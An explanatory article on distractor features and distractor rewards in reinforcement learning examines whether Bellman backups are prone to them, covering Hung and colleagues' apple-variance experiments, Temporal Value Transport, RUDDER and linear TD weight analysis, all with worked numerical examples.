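# Distractor signals and Bellman backups in reinforcement learning

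## What is a Bellman backup, and what counts as a distractor?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so an action that earns no immediate reward may still be the right one. Many of the best-known algorithms therefore learn a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. They improve the estimate with a Bellman backup, which moves each value towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of whatever came next.

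A Bellman backup builds value estimates from other estimates, so it could also spread the influence of inputs that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot's camera might record the wall behind the robot, changes in the light, or a clock whose reading rises as the rewards do. Whether such inputs disturb value learning depends on what the backup computes and on what counts as a distractor.

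### States, values and backups

A Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, a reward function r(s, a), and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. By definition, the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. An observation is the input the agent receives. It can include information that isn't part of the state, such as background scenery, and it can lack information that is, such as the speeds of objects when the agent sees only a single video frame.

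A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. V∗ and Q∗ are the highest values that any policy can reach. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest Q∗ in every state.

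Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates two tasks that use these functions. Prediction means estimating the values of a given policy, and control means finding the best policy. Each has its own backup. For prediction:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

For control, the best next action replaces the average over the policy's actions:

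Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The Q on the right is the current estimate, which may be quite wrong. Updating an estimate from itself in this way is called bootstrapping. It works because each backup brings in some true reward and discounts the estimated future value by γ, so the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Q∗ is the only function that the control backup leaves unchanged.

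Take four states in a row, A, B, C and D. The action "forward" moves the agent one state along and "wait" leaves it in place. Entering D pays 1 and ends the episode, nothing else pays anything, and the discount factor is 0.9. With every estimate at zero to begin with, and V(s) standing for the larger of the two Q-values in a state, three control backups give:

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
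| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After backup 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After backup 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After backup 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Over the first three backups, the reward affects the value of one more state each time, working backward from C. In the first backup, only the step from C yields a reward. In the second, going forward from B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third, going forward from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A fourth backup changes none of the three values.

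### Learning values from experience

These are the exact backups of dynamic programming, which use the true transition probabilities and update every state at once. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no access to P, so it must work from the transitions it experiences, one state and action at a time. Rawat notes that guaranteed convergence is slower this way, but the method still runs where a full sweep over the states would be impossible.

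An agent that learns from samples moves its estimate a little towards a target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [target − V(s)]

where α is the step size. With a Monte Carlo target, the agent waits until the episode ends and uses the return it actually received. With a temporal-difference (TD) target it uses r + γV(s′) straight after the step. Suppose the agent walks from A to D once, with all estimates still at zero. The Monte Carlo targets for A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The TD targets, computed as the agent goes along, are 0, 0 and 1, and even with α = 1 it takes two more walks before A has its proper value. In exchange, a TD target carries the randomness of only one step, while a Monte Carlo return carries the randomness of the whole remaining episode. What the TD target adds is any error in V(s′).

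Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, is the sampled form of the control backup. Its target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), uses the best next action rather than the one the agent took. This makes the method off-policy, meaning the agent can learn about one policy from data that a different policy produced.

A table of values is impractical when the observations are camera images, so Q is usually approximated by a neural network with weights θ. The network computes Q from the observation, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target. Unlike a tabular backup, which changes only the entry being updated, each training step shifts the network's estimates for many inputs, including some the agent has never seen. Those estimates are then used to compute later targets.

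A replay buffer and a target network keep this manageable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and training draws random batches from it. The target network is a second copy of the value network, used to compute the estimates inside the targets. It changes only slowly, for instance by θ_target ← (1 − τ)θ_target + τθ with a small τ.

Q-learning also needs the maximum over next actions, which is easy to find when the agent chooses among four buttons but harder when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints. Actor-critic agents train a separate policy network, the actor, to produce the action, and the value network is called the critic. In two common algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), the critic's target uses the next action that the actor would choose, so the update is close to the prediction backup for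 a policy that keeps changing. Both algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, because maximising over noisy estimates tends to give values that are too high. SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its choices random, while TD3 uses a deterministic actor and updates it less often than the critics.

### Which inputs are distractors

A distractor feature is a part of the observation that can change without changing the optimal values or actions. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024), a paper on masking irrelevant pixels, defines this formally. Pixel i is a distraction in state ŝ if, for every action, the optimal policy's probability and Q∗ are the same in ŝ and in all states that differ from it only in pixel i. The derivative of Q∗ with respect to that pixel is therefore zero in ŝ. The definition applies to each state separately, which seems right because a patch of background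 is irrelevant until a ball rolls across it. It concerns only the optimal functions, and Grooten and colleagues add that a network still in training may well respond to pixels that an optimal policy would ignore.

The kinds of distractor below differ in how easily a learner could mistake them for something useful. The last row describes a reward rather than an input.

| Kind | What produces it | Everyday example |
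|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | A process of its own | Ducks on a pond beside a walker's path |
| Mimicking noise | A process of its own, with the statistics of a real state variable | A disconnected speedometer whose needle wanders at a plausible pace |
| Reward-correlated signal | Often just the passage of time | Daylight growing while a baker fills the shelves |
| Confounded signal | A hidden cause that also affects the agent's actions | A neighbour's chimney smoking on the cold mornings when one puts on gloves |
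| Controllable but unneeded feature | The agent's own actions | A bird that flies off when someone opens the curtain |
| Distractor reward | Events or actions other than the one in question | Berries picked each week while a newly planted tree grows |

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) use the example of ducks on a pond in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* to illustrate that such noise is correlated over time. A duck's position now predicts its position a second later, so a learner that looks for predictable structure will find plenty of it in the ducks' movements.

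Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, built artificial versions of several rows and appended them to the joint positions and velocities of simulated robots. Their mimicking signals are random processes that drift and return to a mean, with scale, variance and autocorrelation matched to real state variables. Such statistics can't distinguish one of these signals, viewed alone, from a real state variable. Their reward-correlated signals combine a ramp of the form 1 − exp(−κt), an oscillation at about the frequency of a gait, and noise. The ramp depends only on t, the time since the episode began, and its shape imitates the reward curve of a typical walking task. The generator never reads the reward, so the correlation presumably depends on the agent too, because a robot that falls over in the first second would not produce that reward curve.

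To create confounded distractors, Liu and colleagues let a hidden variable influence both the robot's actions and a block of extra inputs. The inputs are then correlated with the actions, although neither affects the other. Such an input can even share more information with the actions than a state variable that the actions do affect. Choosing the actions at random removes this correlation because the hidden variable no longer influences the actions.

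In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, a state's value depends on the time remaining. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) defines the Bellman operator for this case, with no discount and a separate Q for every step. In the four-state chain, an agent at A with two steps left cannot reach D, so A has a value of zero, and the agent needs the clock to predict this. An episode clock is a distractor only if the task would otherwise have continued and the experimenter set the time limit for convenience.

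### Uncontrollable is not the same as irrelevant

A signal outside the agent's control is not necessarily a distractor, though several of these examples are outside its control. A driver cannot change a traffic light by steering, for example, but must respond to it to avoid a crash.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward. For someone who wants sunlight in a room, the curtain is controllable and relevant, a bird they can startle is controllable and irrelevant, the weather is uncontrollable and relevant, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. They count only the curtain as useful. An uncontrollable factor can be dropped only if it evolves on its own, does not affect the controllable part, and affects the reward, if at all, only through a separate added term. Wind does not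 meet these conditions for a sailor, because it moves the boat, and neither does a traffic light for a driver, because the reward depends on the light and the driver's action together.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) objects that the approach tends to overlook factors unrelated to control that might still influence the reward. This objection applies to the summary ("useful means controllable and reward-relevant") but less to the factorisation, which has to keep anything that fails the conditions. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which learns control from pixels without any reward data, still takes the stronger shortcut of using only the controllable part of its internal representation, and assumes that visual distractors fall into the rest. That suits a moving background, but it would discard the traffic light along with the clouds. Maran and colleagues give further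 cases where this would go wrong: the agent can't influence the share price in a trading problem or the inflow to a reservoir, but both determine what it should do. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) treats controllability and reward relevance separately and sorts features into all four groups.

Relevance also has borderline cases. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) requires the irrelevant part of the state to carry no information about the reward. A ramp that rises with reward breaks that rule even though it is of no use to the agent, so a method built on the rule could reasonably classify the ramp as task-relevant. The ramp is still a distractor under the definition based on Q∗, and that classification is more useful for studying whether learners get fooled.

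The weather case goes the other way. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards with two added parts, one of which depends only on an exogenous state x, meaning a state that evolves independently of the agent's actions. Their example is a mobile phone network, where the number of badly served users depends on the operator's settings but also, heavily, on how many customers turn up. They prove that the optimal value splits in two:

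V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

Here e is the part of the state that actions can affect. The exogenous term is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared. Customer demand therefore changes Q∗ even where it doesn't affect the best setting. Wang and colleagues would call it a noise distractor in that case. Under the Q∗ definition, however, it is not a distractor feature, and a correct value function has to represent it.

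The reward it brings is still a distractor reward, because it arrives between an action and its consequence and does not depend on that action. A distractor reward may depend on the agent's other actions, as in the berries example. Dietterich and colleagues point out that the agent needs many trials to average out such reward, and that Q-learning needs a very small learning rate. The noise is in the target, so it would affect an agent with a noise-free camera just as much.

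### Exact backups remove distractor dependence

For distractor features there is a short result that settles the ideal case. Write the observation as a pair (s, ξ), with s the true state and ξ the distractor, and assume two things:

r(s, ξ, a) = r(s, a) and P(s′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a)

That is, neither the reward nor the next true state depends on ξ. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) assumes this and also that ξ evolves independently of s and a. The proof does not need the extra condition, so the bird may react to the curtain, and the true state may drive the irrelevant part, as in the model of *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

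Suppose first that the current estimate has no dependence on ξ, so that Q(s, ξ, a) = q(s, a). The control backup gives

r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ q(s′, a′)

and ξ appears nowhere in it. A clean estimate stays clean. Starting from zero, repeated backups converge to Q∗ without ever acquiring any dependence on ξ, and so Q∗ has none either.

Now suppose that the estimate does depend on ξ, perhaps because of random initial weights. Let D(Q) be the largest difference that changing ξ alone can make to Q, over all states and actions. For a given next state s′, the number max_a′ Q(s′, ξ′, a′) varies with ξ′ by at most D(Q), because the maximum of several numbers cannot move further than the number that moves most. Two observations with the same s and different distractors lead to the same distribution over s′. The expected next values can therefore differ by at most D(Q), and the rewards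 are equal. The backup multiplies the next value by γ, so

D(after one backup) ≤ γ D(Q), and D(after n backups) ≤ γⁿ D(Q).

With γ = 0.9, it takes at most 22 backups to bring the dependence below a tenth of its original size. With γ = 0.99, a more common setting, it takes at most 230.

For example, suppose the chain also has a lamp that stays on or off for the whole episode and has no effect. The values of A, B and C start at 0.5 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. After one backup, the largest gap between the "on" and "off" values is 0.45. After two, it is 0.405, at state A. The third backup carries the true reward back to A, whose value becomes 0.81 whether the lamp is on or off, so the gap disappears.

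This result requires the observation to contain s. If the agent cannot see its position, a clock that hints at the position is useful and no longer a distractor. For the prediction backup, the policy must also not react to ξ. Consider a policy that goes forward when the lamp is on and waits when it is off. Its value at A is 0.81 with the lamp on and 0 with it off, and repeated backups will not shrink that difference, because both values are correct. Efroni and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that such policies entangle the irrelevant factors with the true state in the data and can amplify errors. SAC and TD3 are exposed to this because their critics evaluate the actor's current policy. Exact policy improvement would still repair the lamp policy, beginning at C, where going forward earns an immediate reward.

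Distractors therefore introduce no error into the Bellman equation itself, or into an average over infinitely many Monte Carlo returns if the policy does not depend on ξ. A real agent is vulnerable because it differs from the ideal one, first in having finite data. An exact backup covers every combination of s and ξ. Three relevant on-off variables make 8 states, and adding twenty irrelevant ones makes about 8.4 million. A real agent visits few of these. If a clock and the robot's position always advance together in its data, the agent cannot tell from that data which of them the reward depends on. Approximation and optimisation also contribute, because a network of limited size shares its weights across inputs and training stops after a limited number of noisy steps. Finally, the environment can change after training, so that a cue that used to accompany reward no longer does.

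Liu and colleagues used distractors that leave the control problem unchanged. They attribute the damage to finite network capacity and a finite training budget, and add that sufficiently large policies could learn to ignore the extra inputs. That is plausible, but they used only one network size (two hidden layers of 256 units) and one training length (300,000 environment steps), and they leave other combinations to future work.

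## Where does the claim that Bellman backups are prone to distractors come from?

The claim appears in the introduction to *Decision Transformer*, where Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) write that Bellman backups "slowly propagate rewards and are prone to 'distractor' signals". As an alternative, they train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict an agent's actions from a desired return and the recent past. They argue that a transformer can perform credit assignment directly, meaning that it can link a reward to the earlier actions that earned it.

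Chen and colleagues do not define a distractor signal. In the next sentence, they write that transformers may still work with "sparse or distracting rewards", so they probably meant distractor rewards rather than irrelevant parts of the observation. Their preprint has the same wording, and in both versions they cite only reference 7 for the claim.

Reference 7 is Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, a DeepMind paper in Nature Communications. Its 2018 preprint has a long supplement with the task settings and a derivation of the main formula.

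### Thirty seconds of apples

Hung and colleagues wanted to separately control how long an agent waits for the consequence of an action and how much unrelated reward it collects in the meantime. Their tasks take place in a simulated 3D world, which the agent sees in first person at 15 frames per second. Most of the tasks have three phases. In phase 1, which lasts five seconds, the agent can do something useful but earns no immediate reward for it. In phase 2, it spends 30 seconds, or 450 steps, collecting apples in another room. In phase 3, it can earn a distant reward that depends on what happened in phase 1.

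The apples are distractor rewards, because nothing the agent does in phase 1 affects how many there are. Each of 120 squares holds an apple with probability 0.3, and an apple is worth 5 points in the main setting. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a variance of

120 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 630

and so a standard deviation of about 25 points. The distant reward is only 10 points. Luck with the apples therefore typically changes an episode's total by more than the reward the agent is supposed to learn about.

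In Passive Visual Match, the agent starts facing a coloured square. In phase 3 it sees four squares and earns 10 points for walking to the one that matches the first, or 1 point for walking to any other, so choosing at random earns 3.25 on average. This requires memory but no long-term credit assignment, because the agent sees the first square whatever it does and the reward comes almost immediately after the choice in phase 3. Hung and colleagues' Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA), which stores compressed observations and can search them later, solved the task in about the same number of episodes whether the apple phase lasted 0 or 60 seconds.

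Active Visual Match differs only in phase 1. The coloured square is somewhere in a two-room maze, and the agent has to search for it 30 seconds before seeing it becomes useful. When the apples were worth nothing, RMAs with discount factors close to 1 learned to search for the square. With apples worth 1 point each, which gives a variance of about 25, an RMA with a discount factor of 0.998 still learned to search, but more slowly. At a variance of 630, no agent without special help learned to search. One RMA with a discount factor of 0.96 scored about 4.5, slightly above chance, because it sometimes found the square by accident.

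Making apples worth more also raises the average reward, so this comparison alone does not show that variance causes the problem. Hung and colleagues therefore built a version in which an apple worth r points gives those points only with probability 1/r. The average reward stays at 36 points while the variance rises with r. In Active Visual Match, the RMA's performance collapsed as the variance rose.

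They ran the same test on Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key in phase 1 to open a door in phase 3 and reach a 10-point reward. They used a simpler agent built on an LSTM, a recurrent network with limited internal memory, and discounted future rewards little or not at all. The agent learned to fetch the key when the variance was low, but did progressively worse as they raised the variance from about 25 to about 360.

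Another version of Key-to-Door had exactly 36 apples worth 5 points each. The average reward was as high as in the main setting, but the distractor reward did not vary for an agent that collected every apple. Learning in phase 1 was slower while the agent was still learning to collect apples, since its uneven performance made the reward vary. It was slowed much more when the number of apples kept varying after the agent had learned to collect them. Hung and colleagues also tried five learning rates in the hardest of the variance tests, and the one they had used throughout did best. The curves average only five training runs per agent, but these controls are good evidence that the variance of the distractor reward, not its size, causes most of the harm to learning.

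### The signal-to-noise ratio

Hung and colleagues explain this result with a formula. Their agents learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters θ of the policy directly. For the actions in phase 1, the update after one episode is

Δθ = g × R

Here R is the return minus its average, and g is the sum of ∇_θ log π(a | h) over the steps of phase 1, where h is the agent's internal state. Moving θ in the direction g makes the actions the agent took in phase 1 more likely. So after an episode with an above-average return, the agent becomes more likely to repeat everything it did in phase 1, whether or not any of it helped.

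Phase 1 pays nothing, so R = R₂ + R₃, where R₂ comes from the apples and R₃ from the distant reward, each measured from its average. If the apples are independent of what happens in phase 1, then

E[g R₂] = E[g] × E[R₂] = 0

and the expected update is E[g R₃]. The apples do not push the policy in a wrong direction on average. The squared length of this expected update is the signal.

The noise is the variance of the update. R₂ has a mean of zero and is independent of everything else in the expression, so the cross terms vanish:

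Var(Δθ) = Var(R₂) × C + Var(Δθ without phase 2)

where C is the average squared length of g and does not depend on reward. The ratio is therefore

SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / [Var(R₂) × C + Var(Δθ without phase 2)]

It is approximate because the apple phase also changes the contents of the agent's memory, which the derivation ignores.

As a small example, suppose phase 1 is a single choice between taking the key and leaving it. Let θ be the log-odds of taking it, and suppose the agent currently takes it half the time. Then g is +0.5 when the agent takes the key and −0.5 when it doesn't, and C is 0.25. Suppose the agent reaches the 10 points 80% of the time with the key and never without it. The distant reward then averages 8 with the key, 0 without it and 4 overall. The expected update is 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2 with the key and −0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2 without it, so the signal is 2² = 4. Because the agent sometimes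 fails with the key, the update has a variance of 2 even without apples.

| Variance of apple reward | Noise | SNR | Episodes to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 63 | 17.75 | 0.225 | 9 |
| 630 | 159.5 | 0.025 | 80 |

Multiplying the apple variance by ten, from 63 to 630, makes the ratio nine times smaller. It would be exactly ten times smaller if the apples were the only source of noise. Averaging over N independent episodes multiplies the ratio by N, and the last column gives the number of episodes needed to match a single episode without apples. More data therefore solves the problem in principle, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the variance.

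The formula does not include the average apple reward. This fits the result that exactly 36 apples did much less harm than a variable number with the same average.

### Slowness is a separate complaint

The formula assumes a discount factor of 1. A smaller one would reduce the noise from the apples, most of which arrive many steps after phase 1, but it would also reduce the distant reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 450 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.011, so 10 points count for about 0.11. The weight is about 0.41 at 0.998 and about 10⁻⁸ at 0.96, which was enough for Passive Visual Match.

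The discount factor is therefore a compromise between ignoring the apples and noticing the door. In Passive Visual Match, for example, the agent doesn't need to look far ahead, and the RMA did worse with larger discount factors.

Giving a reward a small weight is different from learning about it slowly. The discount factor determines what the agent should value, and at a discount factor of 0.99, even an agent that knew Q∗ exactly would give a reward 450 steps away a weight of 0.011. Bellman backups are slow because, as in the four-state chain, each one carries information about a reward back only one step. A reward 450 steps away therefore takes 450 backups to reach the first state, even without any apples.

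Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, attribute slowness to bias, the error in the estimates used in TD targets, and distraction to variance in Monte Carlo returns. They prove that, with delayed reward, the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For Monte Carlo learning, they prove that the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially. If every state has two possible predecessors, a random reward can add variance to the estimates of up to 2ᵏ states k steps earlier.

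How slow TD is in practice depends on the step size. Consider a row of states with a reward at the end. With a fixed step size of 0.1, bringing the first state's value halfway to its correct level takes about 100 walks along the row when the delay is ten steps and 4,500 when it is 450. This is slow, but the number of walks is proportional to the delay. If each estimate is instead the plain average of all its past targets, which means a step size of 1/n on the nth visit, the early targets, which contained no reward, stay in the average. Each extra step of delay then multiplies the number of walks by roughly 2.7, so a delay of ten steps takes thousands of walks.

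Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a task around each problem. In the first, a bomb lies some distance away on a grid. An agent that visits it has an even chance of earning 1,000 points when the episode ends, but each step towards it brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward. The agent has to learn that the delayed reward outweighs what they call a distracting immediate reward, which requires accurate values for many states along the way. In the other task, The Choice, the agent picks the left or right half of a tree and then moves through it at random. Every node it visits adds a fixed amount to the reward given at the end. Most of that reward does not depend on the initial choice, and a Monte Carlo learner has to average it out.

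They measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return, taking the median of 100 trials. Their own method beat Monte Carlo learning and Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that passes reward back over several steps at once, on both tasks at every delay. Its advantage over Q(λ) grew exponentially with the delay even in The Choice, the task designed to expose the weakness of Monte Carlo learning. That task therefore didn't show that TD works well, presumably because the reward was still delayed.

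The method, RUDDER, changes when the agent receives its reward. An LSTM learns from complete episodes to predict the total return at every step, and the change in its prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward. In Key-to-Door, for example, the prediction should rise when the agent picks up the key, so the agent would receive the reward then. In the ideal case, each new reward has an expected value equal to the difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original task. The expected future reward is then zero, so estimating a Q-value only requires averaging immediate rewards. In practice the predictions contain errors, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that these can create spurious rewards. They also tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by adding it to PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. It learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and finished with a higher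 score in 29. The gain was modest overall but larger in four games they had picked for their delayed rewards.

### Temporal Value Transport

Hung and colleagues' own solution, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), also moves reward back in time, but it uses the agent's memory to decide where the reward should go. An RMA with TVT works as follows:

1. At every step, the agent compresses its observation into a vector and stores it in memory.
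2. Three separate read processes search the memory at every step. Each produces a set of weights w over the 50 stored vectors that best match its query. A number called the read strength determines how strongly these weights favour the best matches.
3. After the episode, the algorithm looks for periods when a read strength was at or above a threshold of 2, and takes the time t′ at which it peaked. It ignores reads that mainly recall something from the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 25 steps at TVT's discount factor of 0.96.
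4. For every step t more than 25 steps before t′, it replaces the reward r_t with r_t + α w[t] V̂(t′ + 1), where α is 0.9 and V̂ is the critic's estimate. It uses the estimate one step after the read because that is the first one to take the recalled memory into account.
5. The agent trains on the altered rewards in the usual way.

Suppose the agent is at the door and expects 8 points, and half the weight of its memory search falls on the moment it picked up the key. TVT then adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 points to the reward at that moment. The apples it collected in between don't enter into the calculation.

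The agent must first pick up the key by chance in a few episodes. At the door, it then learns to search its memory for the key because this helps it predict whether it is about to be rewarded. Once those searches are strong enough, they trigger the transfer of value to phase 1, and the agent starts picking up the key on purpose.

TVT solved Active Visual Match at the full apple variance of 630, faster than any RMA did with worthless apples. It also solved a version with 60 seconds of apples. In the main Key-to-Door setting, it was the only agent that reliably fetched the key. A harder task had five phases, two of them spent on apples. The agent needed a key to open a door, and had to see the coloured square behind the door to choose correctly at the end. TVT solved the task, while the other agents didn't go for the key and chose at chance level. In another task, the agent could touch three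 objects in phase 1 to find out which would be worth points later. TVT usually touched all three, and the RMA touched about one.

The transfers can also do harm on tasks that don't need long-term credit assignment, because a strong memory search may send value back to actions that did not contribute to it. Hung and colleagues tested three such tasks, and TVT did worse than the plain RMA on one that required remembering which direction went with which picture. The journal version also reports that TVT failed on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must find a long sequence of actions by chance before it sees any reward. The agent never got far enough to trigger a transfer.

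### How far the reference supports the claim

Hung and colleagues show convincingly that unrelated rewards can stop an agent from learning what an early action is worth, but they do not show that Bellman backups are the cause. Their formula describes a policy gradient computed from full returns, with a discount factor of 1 and no bootstrapped estimate. The unrelated rewards, which come from apples, enter the noise term because the return includes all of them.

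The experiments didn't test Bellman backups either. In all the three-phase tasks, Hung and colleagues trained the critic on the discounted rewards of the whole episode, which is a Monte Carlo target. The policy update did bootstrap, using a standard method that blends observed rewards with the critic's estimates. But none of the agents had a critic trained by one-step backups, so the results don't show whether distractors would have affected such a critic more or less.

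Hung and colleagues present bootstrapping as a way to reduce variance that adds some bias. TVT is itself a form of bootstrapping, because it adds an estimated value from the distant future to an earlier reward. In their comparison on the same Key-to-Door episodes, TVT's bootstrapped return had nearly a hundred times less variance in phase 1 than the undiscounted sum of rewards. They attribute this to discounting, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

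In the single-choice example, bootstrapping could at best remove all the noise from the policy update. If the critic's values for entering the apple room were exact, 188 points with the key and 180 without, and the policy update used them in place of the observed return, the update would be exactly 2 in every episode.

The critic still has to learn the 8-point difference from data that include the apples. If an agent with the key and an agent without it each pass through their own fixed row of states, repeated TD updates on a fixed set of episodes end up with the same estimates as averaging the Monte Carlo returns, including the same apple noise. TD has an advantage only where different paths lead through the same states and can share what was learned there. Dietterich and colleagues also warn that Q-learning needs a very small learning rate when rewards contain unrelated noise. Backups are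 thus not immune to distractor rewards, but Monte Carlo returns are exposed to them at least as directly. Of the two complaints in Chen and colleagues' sentence, only slowness is specific to methods that pass value back step by step.

Chen and colleagues cite Hung and colleagues a second time, alongside RUDDER, for the more modest claim that methods which associate rewards with particular states can do better when reward is delayed. This is closer to what those two papers found. The Decision Transformer did far better than a TD method on Chen and colleagues' version of Key-to-Door, but that version has an empty middle room where Hung and colleagues had apples, so it tests delayed reward without distractor rewards.

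The sentence also says "signals", which readers could take to include irrelevant inputs such as a moving background or a clock. The reference offers no evidence about those, because Hung and colleagues varied how much reward the apples gave and never added a feature that was correlated with reward without affecting it. Their formula doesn't cover that case either, since it assumes the apples are independent of everything in phase 1. Independent noise like that from the apples averages out over enough episodes, but an input that is correlated with reward in the agent's data can keep looking useful however many episodes the agent collects.

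## How does an irrelevant input gain weight in a value function, and what do backups do with it?

An irrelevant input can vary with reward by luck, because the agent has little data, or because something links the two, as when daylight grows while a baker fills the shelves. How strongly such an input affects value estimates is easiest to calculate for a linear value function, which multiplies each feature of the observation by a weight and adds the results:

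V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_d φ_d(s)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features. A distractor feature does no harm while its weight is zero. Deep networks also learn the features, but their last layer is usually linear, so these calculations describe that layer as long as the features stay fixed.

### Correlation by chance

Suppose an agent has 50 independent samples of reward and 100 features unrelated to it. Each feature's true correlation with reward is zero, but its sample correlation is typically off by about 1/√50, or 0.14. The largest of the 100 sample correlations is usually about 0.4 in absolute value, so that feature appears to explain about 15% of the variation in reward.

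With 1,000 features the largest correlation is about 0.46, and with 100 features and 200 samples it is about 0.19. For d features and n samples it grows roughly as √(log d / n), so the harm grows only slowly as features are added. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Lasso-TD* (Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and colleagues, 2011) proves a bound of this form for samples from a single trajectory, which are not independent.

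Ordinary least squares gives every feature a weight, so the chance correlations add up. If the noise in the target has variance σ², the weights on d useless features fit a share d/n of the noise in n samples, and the predictions at the sampled inputs have an average squared error of σ²d/n. With 50 samples and 10 useless features, this is 0.2σ². The error on new inputs is larger, about 0.26σ² for normally distributed features, and it reaches 4.4σ² with 40 useless features. With 50 or more, the fit reproduces all the noise in the sample.

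TD learning has a similar weakness. *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) analyses least-squares TD (LSTD), which directly computes the weights that further backups would leave unchanged. Measured over all states, the Bellman error (the gap between the value estimates and their backed-up targets) peaked when there were about as many features as distinct states in the data, then fell as the number of features grew. The error on the collected data showed no such peak, so an agent could not have detected the problem from its own data. The peak faded with a stronger penalty on large weights or when the data covered nearly every state. The features were random functions of the state, so the result is about having too many weights for the data, whether or not the features are relevant.

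### Backups multiply the weight of slow signals

A backup also brings in the distractor's future. Let the distractor ξ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let it change from one step to the next by

ξ′ = ρξ + noise

where ρ is its persistence. With ρ = 0 the signal is new at every step, and with ρ = 1 it never changes. Suppose that in the agent's data, a regression of reward on ξ gives it a spurious weight w₀.

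Starting from V = 0, the first backup's targets are just the rewards, so the fitted weight is w₀. The second backup's targets are r + γw₀ξ′. Since ξ′ is on average ρξ, the new weight is w₀ + γρw₀. Every further backup multiplies the current weight by γρ and adds w₀ again, so the weight approaches

w = w₀(1 + γρ + γ²ρ² + …) = w₀ / (1 − γρ)

LSTD reaches the same answer in one step. *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) gives the solution for a single feature as w = b/A, where b is the sum of ξr over the data and A is the sum of ξ(ξ − γξ′). Averaged over the samples, b is w₀ and A is 1 − γρ, so w = w₀/(1 − γρ). *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) gives the matrix version for many features.

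With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 1 for a signal with persistence ρ = 0, about 17 for ρ = 0.95 and 100 for ρ = 1. A small accidental correlation with a flickering light therefore stays small, while the same correlation with a clock can dominate the value function. The ramp 1 − exp(−κt), which Liu and colleagues used in their reward-correlated distractors, is also a slow signal. Its distance from 1 is multiplied by e^−κ at every step, so its persistence is e^−κ. With κ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 50.

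The formula assumes that ξ is uncorrelated with the other features at the same step and at the next. It also assumes that the data come from the policy the agent is evaluating, and that episodes are long enough that their endings don't matter.

The backup's arithmetic is correct given w₀, and the error is in w₀ itself, which comes from the data. If reward really depended on a signal that lasts for many steps, a high reading now would mean extra reward at all those steps. Exact backups remove dependence on the distractor because w₀ is zero with exact rewards, and each backup shrinks the weight by a factor of γρ. Backups on a fixed sample may not remove it, because each one adds w₀ again.

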